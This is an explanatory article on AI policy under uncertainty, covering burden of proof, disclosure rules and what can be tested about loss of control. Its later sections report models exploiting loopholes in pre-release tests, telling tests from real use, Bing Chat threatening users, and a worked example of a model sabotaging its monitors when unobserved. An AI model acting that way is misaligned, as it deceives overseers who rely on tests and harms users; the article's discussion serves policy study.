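The comparison with tobacco shows that people can use a call for evidence as an excuse, but not that they are doing so now. By 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. Nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control. A chemist who asked for more evidence about polywater in 1969 would have been right to do so, despite sounding much like the tobacco industry's witness.

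Each side also questions the other's motives. Andreessen wrote that some AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article didn't list. Financial interests are a reason to check someone's claims more carefully and to want those interests disclosed, but people on both sides have them, and they aren't evidence about whether an AI system could escape control.

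### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because many of those rules would produce the missing evidence.

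They propose 15 goals, which fall roughly into five groups:

- a public institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems
- registration of advanced models, with records of their basic features, security, computing power and shutdown procedures
- risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, a plan for reducing the risks, and monitoring after release
- reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers
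- public access to edited versions of these documents, labels on AI-generated content, and a power for courts to compare one developer's records with another's

By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the goals, while the United States and the United Kingdom each met only the first. The researchers think mandatory records matter because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's worried email may later help someone who sues them.

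Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers, and they reply that the largest companies have already promised to do many of the things the rules would require. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that if it did, this would be because the evidence had persuaded people, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to achieve.

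That second answer depends on somebody using the information. Risk assessments are no use if none of them could change a decision. Governments could make the assessments more useful by stating in advance which findings would lead them to restrict a model and which would lead them to drop a requirement.

### The defence of evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues were criticising the 2024 article. Many of the scholars who wrote it published a fuller version in *Science* the following year, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It argues that policy should help to generate scientific evidence as well as follow it, and that when experts disagree about a category of risk, policymakers should treat the disagreement as a reason to get evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments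 should help scientists form a consensus, including about what they don't know.

The two sides now largely agree on this point but still disagree about expensive or restrictive measures. The 2024 article argued for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and it is reasonable to require more evidence for measures that cost more. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a $100 million measure that would prevent it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above one in 100,000, but a $100 billion measure is worth taking only when the chance is above one in 100.

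On the same figures, even the $100 billion measure needs only a 1 per cent chance of disaster to justify its cost, which is a long way from proof. "A high standard" fits this calculation if it means good reasons to put the chance above 1 per cent. But if it means showing that the disaster will probably happen, it would rule out precautions that are worth their price.

More evidence may also fail to bring the two sides together if it is the wrong kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy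 broadly agree on what AI can do today and on how terrible extinction would be, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast may not represent all experts, but the result suggests that researchers should look for evidence about trends and causes as well as listing more of today's harms.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't recommend particular policies.

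Some evidence about an AI system's risks appears only after people start using it, when the harm may already have begun. By the time researchers have studied one model thoroughly, companies may have replaced it with a more capable one to which the findings don't fully apply.

Governments can reduce the harm from acting too early and from waiting too long. The lifelong bans on blood donors suggest that an early measure that turns out to be useless is easier to remove if it has a review date. Rules that require testing and incident reports shorten the wait for evidence. Neither step helps much if a catastrophe could arrive without warning and leave no chance to respond.

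### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under an AI bill that Politico published in October 2026, the US government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A licensing rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as did the reactor licences that Weinberg described. The developer can't release a model until there is enough evidence that it is safe.

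Suppose companies want to release 100 models. Tests show that 2 are dangerous and 38 are safe, but they are inconclusive for the other 60. One of those 60 is dangerous.

| Who has to prove their case | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government must show danger | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| The developer must show safety | 38 | 0 | 59 |

The licensing rule is better if releasing the one dangerous model would do more harm than holding back 59 safe ones. That is plausible for a global catastrophe but not for a wave of spam. Better tests would make the choice of rule less important. If they settled 50 of the 60 doubtful cases, the two rules would give different results for only 10 models.

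The word "imminent" raises the standard further. Even if officials could show that a model was likely to cause a catastrophe eventually, they might be unable to show that it would happen soon. The burden of proof also falls on the government, which usually knows less than the developer that built the model and ran most of the tests. The government therefore depends heavily on disclosure rules like the ones Casper and colleagues propose.

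Some developers have voluntarily accepted part of the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would. The companies treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to take precautions, but not to withhold the models.

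### What researchers can now test

In 2023, an article in Scientific American accused company laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific" reports that directed regulators towards imaginary scenarios. But researchers can now observe or test some of the conditions necessary for loss of control over AI.

AI systems sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests they are given before release. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users, which the company didn't intend.

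These examples answer part of Andreessen's challenge by showing that a system can act against its operators' intentions without being alive. They are still far from a loss of control; Microsoft, for example, was able to patch Bing Chat.

Developers can also test a model by giving it a chance to sabotage the software that monitors it. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would sabotage its monitors, and that such a model would reveal this in 80 per cent of tests it didn't recognise. If it never recognises a test, passing one test should lower your estimate to about 2 per cent. If it recognises three out of four tests and behaves well in those, passing one should lower your estimate only to about 8 per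 cent.

Some of the abilities the scenario requires can also be measured. According to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. In experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content, which makes it easier to imagine a system getting people to work on its behalf. Replacing those people with machines would be much harder. Richards and colleagues observed that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI software and considered a fully automated economy a distant checkpoint.

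Researchers can also measure how quickly AI improves, which bears on Thorstad's doubts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That is clear progress, but one year's trend can't show that progress will continue until AI far exceeds human intelligence. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

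The central parts of the scenario remain untested. Nobody knows whether a system able to defeat every human safeguard would try to do so, because researchers can safely experiment only on systems they can still control. They also cannot stage a real loss of control to find out whether people would recover, which is one of the questions on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree.
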